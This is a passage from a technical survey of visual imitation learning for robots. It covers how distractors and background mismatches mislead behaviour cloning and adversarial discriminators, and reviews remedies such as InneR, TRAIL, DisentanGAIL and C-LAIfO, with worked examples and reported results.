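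The worst noise depends on what the agent does, and an ordinary opaque background is enough to cause it. Suppose the expert's background has brightness 0.5, the agent's background 0.9 and the robot 0.6, and part of the robot covers the right one of two neighboring pixels in the expert's picture. If the agent matches this pose, the left pixel shows background in both pictures and adds $(0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.16$ to the squared distance, while the right pixel shows the robot in both and adds nothing. If the agent's robot covers the left pixel instead, the left adds $(0.6 - 0.5)^2 = 0.01$ and the right $(0.9 - 0.6)^2 = 0.09$. The wrong pose is closer to the expert's picture, at 0.10 against 0.16. The same happens whenever the robot's brightness lies between those of the two backgrounds, because the robot hides a large mismatch and creates two smaller ones whose squares add up to less. An agent trained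 on a pixel reward in such a scene would learn to avoid the expert's pose, and more training would reinforce this.

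## Policies copied directly from clean demonstrations

Behaviour cloning computes no reward, so a visual distractor can only do harm through how the policy processes the image. This makes it a useful comparison for the reward-based methods. Cloned policies fail under distractors partly because they rely on the wrong cues, and partly because they have not learned to recover from a wrong action.

### Cues that accompany the right action

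*Causal confusion* is a policy's reliance on something that accompanied the expert's action but didn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian to predict braking, and it drives better.

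Testing the policy on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because the light comes on during braking in those recordings too. When de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen in the video game Pong, their policy predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

Suppose an arm has to move to a block, and in every demonstration an apple sits the same distance to the right of the block. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the displacements of the block and the apple from their average positions, and let the policy be $a = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every demonstration, any weights that add up to 1 copy the expert perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally, so it ends at $w_1 = w_2 = ½$. If someone then moves the apple 10 cm and leaves the block alone, the arm misses the block by 5 cm. Training on more demonstrations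 with the same spacing would produce the same weights.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, such as policies that see their own history and learn to repeat their last action. It describes all these cases as a persistent hazard, because each has so far needed its own fix or an expert to answer queries during practice.

A plain backdrop can't cause quite this kind of confusion, because a background that never varies can't help predict the expert's actions. But a policy trained on clean recordings may learn a crude cue that is enough to reproduce them. If the target is the only red object in the demonstrations, the policy can copy the expert perfectly by moving towards anything red.

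### How errors compound

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for why small error rates matter. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and is completely lost after its first error. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps of an episode of length $H$, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

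$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2} \quad\text{when } \varepsilon H \text{ is small.}$$

With one error per 10,000 steps, the walker would lose about 48 of its 1,000 steps on average. In an episode twice as long, it would lose about 187. If a distractor made errors ten times as frequent, the walker would lose about 368 of 1,000 steps. At that error rate, a policy that recovered immediately from each error would lose one step on average.

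For robots, the error can grow even faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that it can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the dynamics are stable, although demonstrations that cover enough situations avoid this. The classic remedy is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It runs the learner's policy, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations that come up, and trains on those choices. This requires an expert who is available during training, so recorded demonstrations aren't enough.

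### A penalty for inconsistent responses

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu et al., 2026) presents InneR, a method meant to make a cloned policy ignore irrelevant objects without telling it which ones they are. InneR assumes that if moving an object, such as a banana, doesn't change the right action in one state, it won't in similar states either.

Let the policy turn a state of $n$ numbers into an action of $m$ numbers, with $n > m$. Its Jacobian $J(s)$ is the $m \times n$ matrix that says how much each action number changes when each state number changes slightly. In the simplest version of InneR, the matrix

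$$A(s) = J(s)^{\top} J(s)$$

gives the squared change in the action, $\Delta^{\top} A(s)\,\Delta$, for any small change $\Delta$ in the state. Because $n > m$, the policy always ignores at least $n - m$ directions of change, but they may be different directions in different states. InneR groups each state with others in which the policy responds to similar directions, usually eight states in all, and averages their matrices. If $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of the average, the penalty is

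$$\frac{\lambda_{m+1} + \dots + \lambda_n}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n},$$

which is zero when all the states in the group ignore the same $n - m$ directions. The grouping matters because relevance can change during a task. An arm that stacks one cube on another can ignore the second cube until it has picked up the first.

For example, a policy might choose a single action number from two state numbers, the positions of a block and an apple. If $J$ is $(1, 0.5)$ in one state and $(1, -0.5)$ in another, the average of $A$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, and the penalty is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. If the policy ignores the apple in both states, the penalty falls to zero and the response to the block stays the same. Older penalties on the size of $J$ would have weakened the responses to both objects.

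But a policy with $J = (½, ½)$ in every state also has a penalty of zero. InneR therefore can't remove a false cue that the policy uses consistently, like the apple in the earlier example. It removes erratic responses, which are common when a flexible network has few demonstrations to learn from. InneR reduced causal confusion but didn't eliminate it in a simulation where irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal during training and none during testing. A simple network's average distance from the goal fell from 7.0 to 3.2.

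Christie and colleagues then tested a real robot arm on closing a coffee maker, stacking two cubes and pushing a pot, with an apple, an orange and a banana as distractors. Vision software tracked every object and passed its position to the policy, which did not see images. Each distractor therefore added a few irrelevant numbers to the input, in both training and testing. The experiment measures how well a policy ignores irrelevant information already separated out for it, which is easier than ignoring an unfamiliar background in an image.

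With no distractors, InneR and plain cloning had similar success rates across the three tasks, 75% and 73%. With three distractors, InneR succeeded in 57% of trials and cloning in 18%. The coffee-maker task was tested in the most detail, with 20 trials per method at each number of distractors from zero to three. Cloning's success rate fell from 75% to 30%, a trend of −14.5 percentage points per distractor ($p = 0.005$). InneR's stayed between 60% and 80%, with a trend of −5.5 points per distractor ($p = 0.23$).

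The InneR result neither establishes a decline nor rules one out. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics puts the difference between the two slopes at about 1.3 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that InneR declines more slowly. There is much stronger evidence that InneR does better than cloning when distractors are present. Over the 60 trials with at least one distractor, it succeeded in 68% and cloning in 37% ($p < 0.001$).

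To test whether the policy ignored the fruit, Christie and colleagues shifted one object at a time by 1 cm in the policy's input and measured how far the commanded gripper position moved. InneR responded 15% to 19% less to the distractors than cloning did, while its response to the relevant objects stayed within 13% of cloning's. This change is surprisingly small given the threefold difference in success. Part of the explanation may be that errors compound, so a slightly smaller error at each step can prevent the first one the policy can't recover from.

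InneR was less helpful against sensor noise. In the coffee-maker task with three distractors, Christie and colleagues added fresh random noise to every object position at each control step and ran ten trials per noise level. At 1 mm of noise, InneR succeeded in 50% of trials and cloning in 20%. At 1.5 mm, the rates were 40% and 10%. At 2 mm, InneR failed. InneR had the highest success rate up to 1.5 mm, but its rate fell about as fast as the other methods' rates. This is expected because the noise also affects the position of the coffee maker, which the policy has to use.

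Nobody has yet shown that the method works on images. It made training at least five times slower even when the state had only 16 numbers, and the amount of computation grows with input size. For a colour frame of 84 by 84 pixels, $A$ would have about 448 million entries.

### Clean training, changed scenes

Several recent experiments do use images, and the losses are often much larger. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, trained a two-armed robot on demonstrations with one tabletop and one kind of lighting. Their policy also learned to predict future video frames, but like an ordinary clone it learned only from recordings. They ran 30 trials for each of five tasks in every scene, and compared ordinary training with a version that covered random parts of the training images:

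| Scene | Ordinary training | Training with covered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7% | 78.0% |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3% | 65.3% |
| Low light | 10.0% | 72.7% |
| Extra objects | 49.3% | 56.0% |

The ordinary policy failed almost completely when the tabletop was blue, even though the task was the same. A simulated experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests why. They rendered identical physical states with different table and wall textures and measured how much the policy's actions changed. Across 13 training methods, policies whose actions changed more succeeded less often against new backgrounds, with a correlation of −0.97. Only the image differed, so the changes in action came from how the policy processed it. However, each training method was run only once.

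Covering parts of the images helped much less against extra objects. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, had more success by blending unrelated pictures into the training images, mostly in areas that had little influence on the encoder's output. Averaged over three kinds of cloned policy, this reduced the drop in success rate from 72 to 19 points for new backgrounds and from 48 to 10 points for added objects. The method depends on the encoder already responding to the right things, because it largely preserves the parts of the image that influence the encoder, even if they are false cues.

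The choice of encoder also matters. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* tested several pretrained encoders with the same policy design, running 12 trials per task in each condition. Its own encoder, which had learned to match images with human hand movements, averaged 81% success on three tasks in the original scene. Success dropped by at least a third in every changed scene, to 51% with the extra bulb, 43% in dim light and 53% with the book and toy tower. With MVP, an encoder that had learned to fill in missing parts of images, success fell from 52% to 6%, 17% and 10% in the same three conditions.

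Added objects can also misdirect a robot without impairing its skill. *What Matters, When?* examined where the transformer policy ACT went wrong. On a physical arm, ACT succeeded in 17 and 16 of 20 clean trials on the two tasks but failed completely with mixed distractors. In simulation, a mixture of competing objects and containers reduced its success from nearly 100% to 39.5% and 14.0%. With three objects of the target's colour in view, the simulated arm picked up the right object only 39% of the time, but after a correct pick it lifted the object in 94% of cases and then placed it in 96%. With added containers of the right shape, the arm picked up the right object 98% of the time but then placed it correctly in only 34% of cases.

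*WorldAug* (2026) also finds that success falls as more objects share the target's colour. Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove the problem. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), the success rate of the pretrained robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$ across two tasks fell from 90% to 35% when a similar object lay next to the target, such as a carrot beside a cucumber. There were only ten trials per task.

By contrast, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) finds that lookalikes do relatively little damage on its tasks, while distractors designed to test reliance on position do more. It concludes that the policies had learned where the target usually is. These results are compatible if a policy uses whatever cue was sufficient in its demonstrations, which may be colour in one set of tasks and position in another.

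A policy that relies on position can appear robust because it hardly uses the image. *RE4* (Chawla and Shome, 2026) added one, two or three new objects to simulated tasks for an image-based diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The policy's success rate at picking up and placing a can fell from 97% to 26%, 30% and 8%, respectively, but barely fell on two other tasks, Lift and Square. Chawla and Shome attribute these small drops to starting positions so similar that the policy could ignore the image. Their other results support this explanation for Square, where success fell from 84% to 12% without any distractors when the starting positions were unlike those in the demonstrations.

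### Removing six cubes

Removing irrelevant objects can be as harmful as adding them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained ACT in simulation to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes, always in the same places and colours, lay on the table in every demonstration. The policy succeeded in 89% of episodes with these cubes present. When they were removed, it still touched the red cube in 87% of episodes but completed the task in 23%.

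Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to causal confusion, but cubes that never changed across the demonstrations could not have predicted the expert's actions. The policy may have used the cubes as landmarks, or removing them may have produced features it had never encountered. Varying the number, positions and colours of the cubes in the demonstrations raised the success rate without cubes to as much as 91%, which is consistent with either explanation.

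Their own remedy adapts an idea from de Haan and colleagues. During training, it switches off a random selection of image features each time, so the policy learns to act with many selections. It then runs the policy with various selections and looks for the one that earns the highest reward. This reached 82% without the cubes, compared with 48% for a random selection, so choosing by reward accounted for much of the gain.

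An agent that can practise in the changed scene has the same advantage, and it can also learn to recover from its own mistakes. But its reward limits how well it can adapt. Chen and colleagues rewarded touching, lifting and passing the cube, regardless of how the table looked. An ideal discriminator trained on demonstrations with the six cubes would have given every selection of features the same reward, so the search would have had no basis for choosing between them.

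## Stopping the discriminator from using irrelevant features (TRAIL)

Just two irrelevant blocks can make a real discriminator fail in much the same way. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) showed this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images, and proposed a remedy called TRAIL. Newer methods have replaced TRAIL, but its experiments isolate the failure well.

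### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

Early in training, a discriminator can distinguish the agent from the expert by task features, such as whether the gripper holds the block, or by irrelevant ones, such as image brightness. As the agent improves, its task features become too similar to the expert's to distinguish the two, so the discriminator has to rely more on the irrelevant ones. Żołna and colleagues argue that the reward then becomes uninformative and the agent gets worse again.

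A small model shows the shift. Let $t$ be a task feature and $b$ an irrelevant one, independent of each other and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both expert and agent. The ideal discriminator's raw score is then

$$h(t, b) = \Delta_t\,(t - m_t) + \Delta_b\,(b - m_b),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the gap between the expert's average and the agent's, and each $m$ is the midpoint between those averages. If a beginner is 3 units from the expert on the task feature and 1 unit on brightness, the score is three times as sensitive to the task as to brightness. Once practice has cut the task gap to 0.3, the score is over three times as sensitive to brightness. The task term would shrink in a clean scene too, but there nothing would drown it out while the agent still had something to learn.

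This is less of a problem for image generators because they control every pixel and can correct the brightness. A robot can't change the lighting or the objects' initial positions.

Some differences between the agent's movements and the expert's survive long training even without distractors. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's retraining test with a simulated humanoid that had learned to walk by adversarial imitation. The retrained discriminator very quickly learned to tell the two apart perfectly.

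### Constraining sets and a reversed loss

TRAIL needs two *constraining sets*, one of expert images and one of agent images, that differ only in irrelevant features. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of every episode, when neither expert nor agent has done much. In the running example, these frames show one walker in front of the plain backdrop and the other in front of the video, so a discriminator that can tell them apart must be using the backdrop. The alternative is to record random actions in both environments, which requires access to the expert environment.

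Each update draws $N$ ordinary images from the expert and $N$ from the agent, $s_E$ and $s_A$, along with constraining images $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$. The usual GAIL objective is

$$G(s_E, s_A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log D\big(s_E^{(i)}\big) + \log\big(1 - D\big(s_A^{(i)}\big)\big).$$

TRAIL then measures the discriminator's accuracy on the constraining images, which is the average of two shares: expert images with $D \geq ½$ and agent images with $D < ½$. Guessing gives an accuracy of ½. The discriminator maximises

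$$G(s_E, s_A) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy} \geq ½\big]\; G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The minus sign reverses the loss on the constraining images. It pushes $D$ down on early expert frames and up on early agent frames, so the network unlearns whatever separated them.

The reversed term has no upper limit because $-\log D$ keeps growing as $D$ approaches zero. If training always included this term, the discriminator could learn to associate the plain backdrop with the agent, which would be just as useless. To avoid this, the accuracy test switches the term off when accuracy falls below chance.

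TRAIL also ends practice episodes early. Once the agent succeeds often, its frames look like the expert's, and the discriminator can tell them apart only by irrelevant features. TRAIL therefore restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has been above its running median for the episode for ten steps in a row, which keeps success rare in the agent's data.

Early stopping raises the reward for frames showing success by making them rarer in the agent's data. The ideal discriminator is $D^* = p/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are a frame's densities in the expert's and agent's data. Suppose that frames showing success make up 40% of the expert's data and are otherwise identical for expert and agent. If they also make up 40% of the agent's data, $D^*$ is ½ on those frames and the reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ is 0.69. If early stopping reduces the agent's share to 4%, $D^*$ rises to 0.91 and the reward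 to 2.4.

Early stopping alone, without a constraining set, brought GAIL to human performance on three tasks with a simulated Jaco arm: lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work well, but the results depended heavily on the number chosen.

### Two irrelevant blocks

For each task, Żołna and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations by people steering the simulated arm. Each evaluation episode lasted 200 steps, and the agent scored 1 for every step at which the task was solved. TRAIL reached expert level on four tasks without deliberate distractors: lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block. GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion. An agent trained on the true reward solved only lifting, probably because that reward stays at zero until the task is solved and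 so gives no guidance before then.

They then added a blue and a green block to the lifting task, which only involves a red cube. The baseline in the table is GAIL with early stopping, which differs from TRAIL only in having no constraining sets. The figures are approximate and give the best reward in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over repeated runs:

| Task | Data augmentation | Baseline | TRAIL |
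|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With augmentation, the extra blocks cost the baseline over four fifths of its reward, while TRAIL lost nothing.

This experiment had no visual mismatch in the usual sense, because the expert and agent worked in the same scene with randomly placed blocks. Żołna and colleagues conclude that the baseline's discriminator memorised the block positions in the 100 demonstrations. A rough count shows why adding two blocks makes this memorisation so effective. The workspace is 35 cm square, which is about 77 squares with 4 cm sides. If the positions are uniformly random, 100 placements of one cube cover about 73% of those squares, so the discriminator can infer little from the cube's starting position about whether an image came from the expert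 or the agent. Three blocks have about 457,000 possible arrangements, of which 100 demonstrations cover roughly one in 4,600. Nearly every arrangement the agent encounters is therefore absent from the demonstrations, and the discriminator can recognise the expert's frames by their arrangement. The extra blocks also tend to stay put while the arm lifts the red cube, so the discriminator can use their positions throughout the episode.

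Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, practice episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify an image's source. The baseline did much better, even though the final evaluation still used new positions. In the second, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 new demonstrations and kept them out of training. The baseline's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below ½, so it classified unseen expert behaviour as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator gave both groups similar scores.

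A test with a changed gripper colour is closer to the walker's problem. The gripper was light in one environment and dark in the other, roughly like a real robot that had become worn after the demonstrations. The baseline's performance fell, but TRAIL outscored the human demonstrators, which is possible because an agent that lifts the cube sooner earns more. With both the colour change and the extra blocks, TRAIL learned more slowly but still overtook behaviour cloning, while GAIL learned almost nothing. In this harder task, constraining sets made from early frames and from random play worked about equally well.

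TRAIL needed data augmentation as well as the constraining sets. Without augmentation, its reward with extra blocks fell from about 180 to 10. The augmentation randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, cropped and rotated them, added noise and sometimes removed a camera view. It probably mattered because 100 demonstrations supply only 1,000 early expert frames, which a network could memorise as exceptions while still recognising the block arrangements in later frames.

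Other experiments with GAIL on images show that the benefit of augmentation varies greatly between tasks. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022), GAIL achieved a higher return than behaviour cloning on a finger-spinning task, but its return was zero when the discriminator's images were not augmented. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), augmentation raised GAIL's average score from 0.46 to 0.98 on one task and from 0.98 to 0.99 on another.

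### A perfect discriminator that teaches little

To see what happens when a discriminator fully exploits an irrelevant cue, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. On the plain lifting task, the agent eventually earned about half as much reward as TRAIL. With the extra blocks, its average reward was less than 5.

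Half is surprisingly good for a reward that is the same in every agent frame. The agent could learn because its replay buffer also contained the demonstrations, which had a reward of 1. The critic can learn from these that states like the expert's are valuable, and the policy can learn to reach them. With the extra blocks, the critic too can presumably identify the demonstrations by their block positions, so what it learns from them no longer applies to the agent's own frames.

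Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *TAD* that a learned discriminator behaved much like the oracle. They trained a large robot policy to imitate a stronger one, using a discriminator that received physical measurements and actions. The discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few updates, but the policy succeeded in 25.4% of attempts, compared with 26.2% before this training. Training the discriminator less reduced its accuracy to 70–80%, but the policy still succeeded in only about 26% of attempts.

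They then restricted the discriminator to eight joint positions, an extreme way of removing irrelevant features. This didn't help either until they raised the policy's learning rate, after which success reached 68.8%. The earlier failures may therefore be partly due to the policy learning too slowly. Joint positions also leave out the object the robot has to move, so the reward can't directly measure whether the task is done.

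The robot's commands can also give the discriminator an easy cue. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a robotic table game in which the simulated expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 m/s. The imitating agent could go up to 1.0 m/s and commanded exactly that speed in 99.65% of steps. They warn that the discriminator may have told agent from expert by speed alone, although they can't tell whether this caused the agent's poor play.

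### Can generic regularisation do the same job?

Żołna and colleagues argue that generic regularisation can't solve this problem in general. A discriminator needs the red cube's position to reward lifting it, and a restriction that hides the blue and green blocks would tend to hide the red cube too. If the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the task, strong regularisation could even push the discriminator towards that feature. Someone therefore has to supply information about what is irrelevant.

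Most of their results fit this argument. The baseline failed with extra blocks despite augmentation. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, did slightly better than plain GAIL but also failed with the extra blocks. Orsini and colleagues had found it the best regulariser overall in experiments on physical states. Domain-confusion training, which penalises features that reveal which environment an image came from, was not enough either.

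One generic method did much better, however. It passed the images through a convolutional network with fixed random weights and trained only a tiny discriminator on the output. Combined with early stopping, it beat behaviour cloning on the task with extra blocks, though TRAIL still earned more reward. This method makes the arrangements harder to memorise but doesn't indicate which block matters.

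So the argument is too strong for the memorised blocks, which are a case of overfitting, because with enough demonstrations the block positions would stop identifying the expert. More demonstrations can't help with the gripper, because its colour differs between expert and agent in every frame. Augmentation could remove that difference only if it varied the gripper's colour relative to the table, which changing the brightness of the whole picture doesn't do.

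### Looking for cues that stay reliable

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) tries to identify irrelevant features from variation in the data, without using constraining sets. It assumes that the data come from several settings, such as demonstrations by different experts. An accidental cue should vary in reliability across these settings, unlike a genuine one.

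Their method multiplies the discriminator's raw score $h$ by a number $w$ and checks whether a value other than 1 would fit a setting better. If $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the classification loss in setting $e$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\, \mathcal{L}_e(w h)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. A slope other than zero means that the discriminator is too confident in that setting, or not confident enough.

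Suppose the discriminator uses a single cue, which gives a score of $+c$ or $-c$ and points to the right answer with probability $q_e$. The slope is then

$$c\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}} - q_e\right).$$

If the cue is right 80% of the time in every setting, the slope is zero in all of them at $c = 1.39$, so the penalty does not remove the cue. If it is right 90% of the time in one setting and 60% in another, only $c = 0$ makes both slopes zero, so the penalty discourages using the cue.

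The same arithmetic suggests that the penalty would not help the walker. Every demonstration has the plain backdrop and every practice frame has the video, so the backdrop distinguishes the two 100% of the time in every setting. The slope is then nearly zero for any confident score; at $c = 8$ it is about −0.003. The penalty could catch this cue only if the backdrop varied in the demonstrations.

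Ovinnikov and Buhmann also treat successive policies in a replay buffer as different settings, which could make the problem worse. As the agent improves, the walker's pose becomes a less reliable cue, while the backdrop stays perfectly reliable. The penalty would therefore discourage the discriminator from using the pose.

The paper tested the penalty on physical states and left images to future work. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, when the policy learned from stored experience, the penalty raised GAIL's return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. The paper also reports a consistent benefit on a simple navigation task, but its figures are mixed. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL did better without the penalty than with it at any of the four strengths tested.

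In a follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) found that the penalty had no significant effect during adversarial training. It helped when they used the finished reward to train a new policy under altered physics. An agent facing a visual mismatch needs a useful reward while it is still learning, so these results further weaken the case that the penalty would help it.

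### Distractors that arrive later

TRAIL assumes that the irrelevant differences are visible before any task behaviour begins. The extra blocks and the gripper colour meet this condition, and none of the experiments used a moving background. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable constraining sets would be difficult or impossible to construct for some differences that change over time.

If someone walks behind the walker at step 300 of every practice episode, no early frame contains that person, so the constraint doesn't stop the discriminator from using the person's presence. A video that starts at a random point in each episode is easier to handle, because the early frames of many episodes together show most of the clip.

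Using more early frames extends the constraint only a little. In tests on two tasks with the Jaco arm, using 1 to 20 frames worked well, but performance gradually declined beyond 20 frames, or one second of control. Later frames probably contain some task behaviour, which the constraint also teaches the discriminator to ignore. Random play can last a whole episode, so it would include the person at step 300. It would still miss scenery that appears only when the agent does well, such as the background revealed when a camera follows a walker across the room.

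The discriminator may not fully ignore even a backdrop that is present from the start, because the early frames show it only behind a robot near its starting position. Whether the discriminator also ignores the backdrop behind a standing walker depends on how the network generalises.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) later kept the constraint but changed how it is applied. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, they used the first ten frames to train a reward model on stored recordings, with no further practice. They replaced the accuracy test with a simpler one, which applies the reversed loss when early expert frames score higher on average than early frames from the other recordings. Compared with generic regularisation alone, the constraint raised the return from 173 to 224 on a sliding task but lowered it from 232 to 178 on stacking a banana. A different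 correction, which allows for some unlabelled recordings being successful, worked best overall.

*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) uses the random-play version again. Cetin and Celiktutan record aimless behaviour in both environments and require the discriminator's internal features to contain almost no information about which environment each of those images came from.

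## Learning features that look the same in both environments (DisentanGAIL and C-LAIfO)

TRAIL penalises a discriminator for using irrelevant features. Another approach puts an encoder in front of the discriminator and trains the encoder to produce features that don't reveal which environment an image came from. If the features contain no trace of the backdrop, the discriminator can only use behaviour to tell the expert from the agent. But the expert and the agent also behave differently, at least at first, so features that describe behaviour also help identify the environment.

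### A reversed gradient

Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, divided the discriminator into a feature extractor and two classifiers. One classifier takes the features of two images, four steps apart, and judges whether they show expert behaviour. Its output is the agent's reward. The other takes the features of a single image and guesses the environment. Both classifiers learn in the usual way, by reducing their losses $L_{\text{behaviour}}$ and $L_{\text{env}}$. But the training signal from the environment classifier changes sign before it reaches the extractor, whose weights $\theta$ therefore change in the direction

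$$-\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{behaviour}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{env}}}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

The extractor learns features that make expert behaviour easy to recognise and the environment hard to recognise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two goals. Stadie and colleagues also recorded a non-expert in the expert environment, so that the labels "expert behaviour" and "expert environment" did not always coincide.

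They tested the method on three simple simulated tasks, with changes in colour, camera angle or arm length between the environments. The reversed gradient was essential for good performance on all three, but its weight $\lambda$ was hard to set. When $\lambda$ was too low, the features still revealed which environment an observation came from, and learning was slower. When it was too high, training destroyed information needed to compute the reward. The method failed at balancing a pendulum when the camera angle changed, because the features retained too little information. The pendulum experiments that Stadie and colleagues report change only the colour of the pole.

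### Limiting the information instead of removing it

Cetin and Celiktutan use a toy example to show why complete invariance can be too strict a requirement. Each image consists of two binary digits, $x$ for the environment and $y$ for whether the expert or agent is at the target. The expert is at the target in 8 of its 12 images, and the agent in 2 of its 12. A good feature would keep $y$ and discard $x$. But an image taken at the target has an 80% chance of being the expert's, compared with 29% for an image taken elsewhere, so $y$ also contains information about the environment. If the features may contain no such information, the encoder has to discard $y$ too, which leaves nothing to base a reward on.

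The size of such a clue is its *mutual information* with the environment $d$,

$$I(z; d) = H(d) - H(d \mid z),$$

which is the number of bits by which knowing the feature $z$ reduces the uncertainty about $d$. In the example, $x$ carries 1 bit, the maximum, while $y$ carries about 0.2 bits. A limit somewhere between the two would exclude $x$ and allow $y$.

DisentanGAIL, which Cetin and Celiktutan built on this idea, limits how much information the features may carry about the environment. The limit is 0.99 bits for the demonstrations and the agent's practice images, and 0.001 bits for *prior data*, the aimless behaviour recorded in both environments. The stricter limit is reasonable for random behaviour. If random actions have the same distribution and the same effects in both environments, they lead to the same states equally often, so a feature that depends only on the underlying state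 carries no information about the environment.

The 0.99-bit limit is very loose by comparison. A feature that identifies the environment correctly 99.9% of the time carries 0.989 bits, which is just within it. (Actual training is somewhat stricter, because the penalty that enforces the limit continues to act below it.) One would therefore expect the prior data to do much of the work when the scene changes. The results are consistent with this, at least for Reacher, the arm that has to touch a target. In these scores, 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert:

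| Version | Reacher, tilted camera | Pendulum, new colour |
|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without prior data | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| With the 0.99-bit limit lowered to 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Third-person imitation | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 bits worked about as well as 0.99, so the exact value matters little until it gets close to zero. Performance dropped at 0.01, as the toy example predicts. The pendulum scores varied a lot between runs, so the difference that prior data made there could be chance.

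Enforcing either limit requires estimating the mutual information with another neural network. If that network gets stuck, the encoder can encode information about the environment in a form the network doesn't detect. Cetin and Celiktutan call this *domain information disguising*. To prevent it, they train two such networks, use the higher estimate, and limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change with the features.

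DisentanGAIL also did well on four harder tasks in which the robot's body differed as well as its colour, scoring between 0.71 and 0.92, while third-person imitation scored at most 0.36. But each score is for the best policy found so far in the run, which an engineer couldn't identify without the true reward. The policy also received physical measurements instead of images, so the visual mismatch could only affect the reward. The experiments show that the reward can still work after a change of colour or a camera tilt of 14 degrees, but they don't test moving backgrounds or whether an agent can also learn to act from the altered images.

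### One embedding for the reward and the policy

Giammarino and colleagues' 2024 method, C-LAIfO, uses a single embedding for the discriminator, the critic and the policy. It extends their earlier algorithm from *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations Using Latent Information*, LAIfO, which assumes that the expert and agent share the same scene.

The encoder $\phi$ turns the last three frames into an embedding $z$, and the three frames ending one step later into $z'$. The discriminator receives the pair $(z, z')$, and the agent's reward is $-\log(1 - D(z, z'))$. Because the pair shows how the scene changed, the discriminator can evaluate behaviour without the expert's actions, so the demonstrations can be plain video.

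Training the discriminator does not change the encoder. The encoder learns partly from the critic, whose loss for an action $a$ is

$$\Big(Q(\tilde z, a) - \big[\,r(z, z') + \gamma\, Q(\tilde z', a')\,\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and a tilde marks the embedding of a randomly altered copy of the frames. (C-LAIfO actually trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the bracket.) The gradient of this loss passes through the critic into the encoder, which pushes the embedding to retain whatever helps predict the reward.

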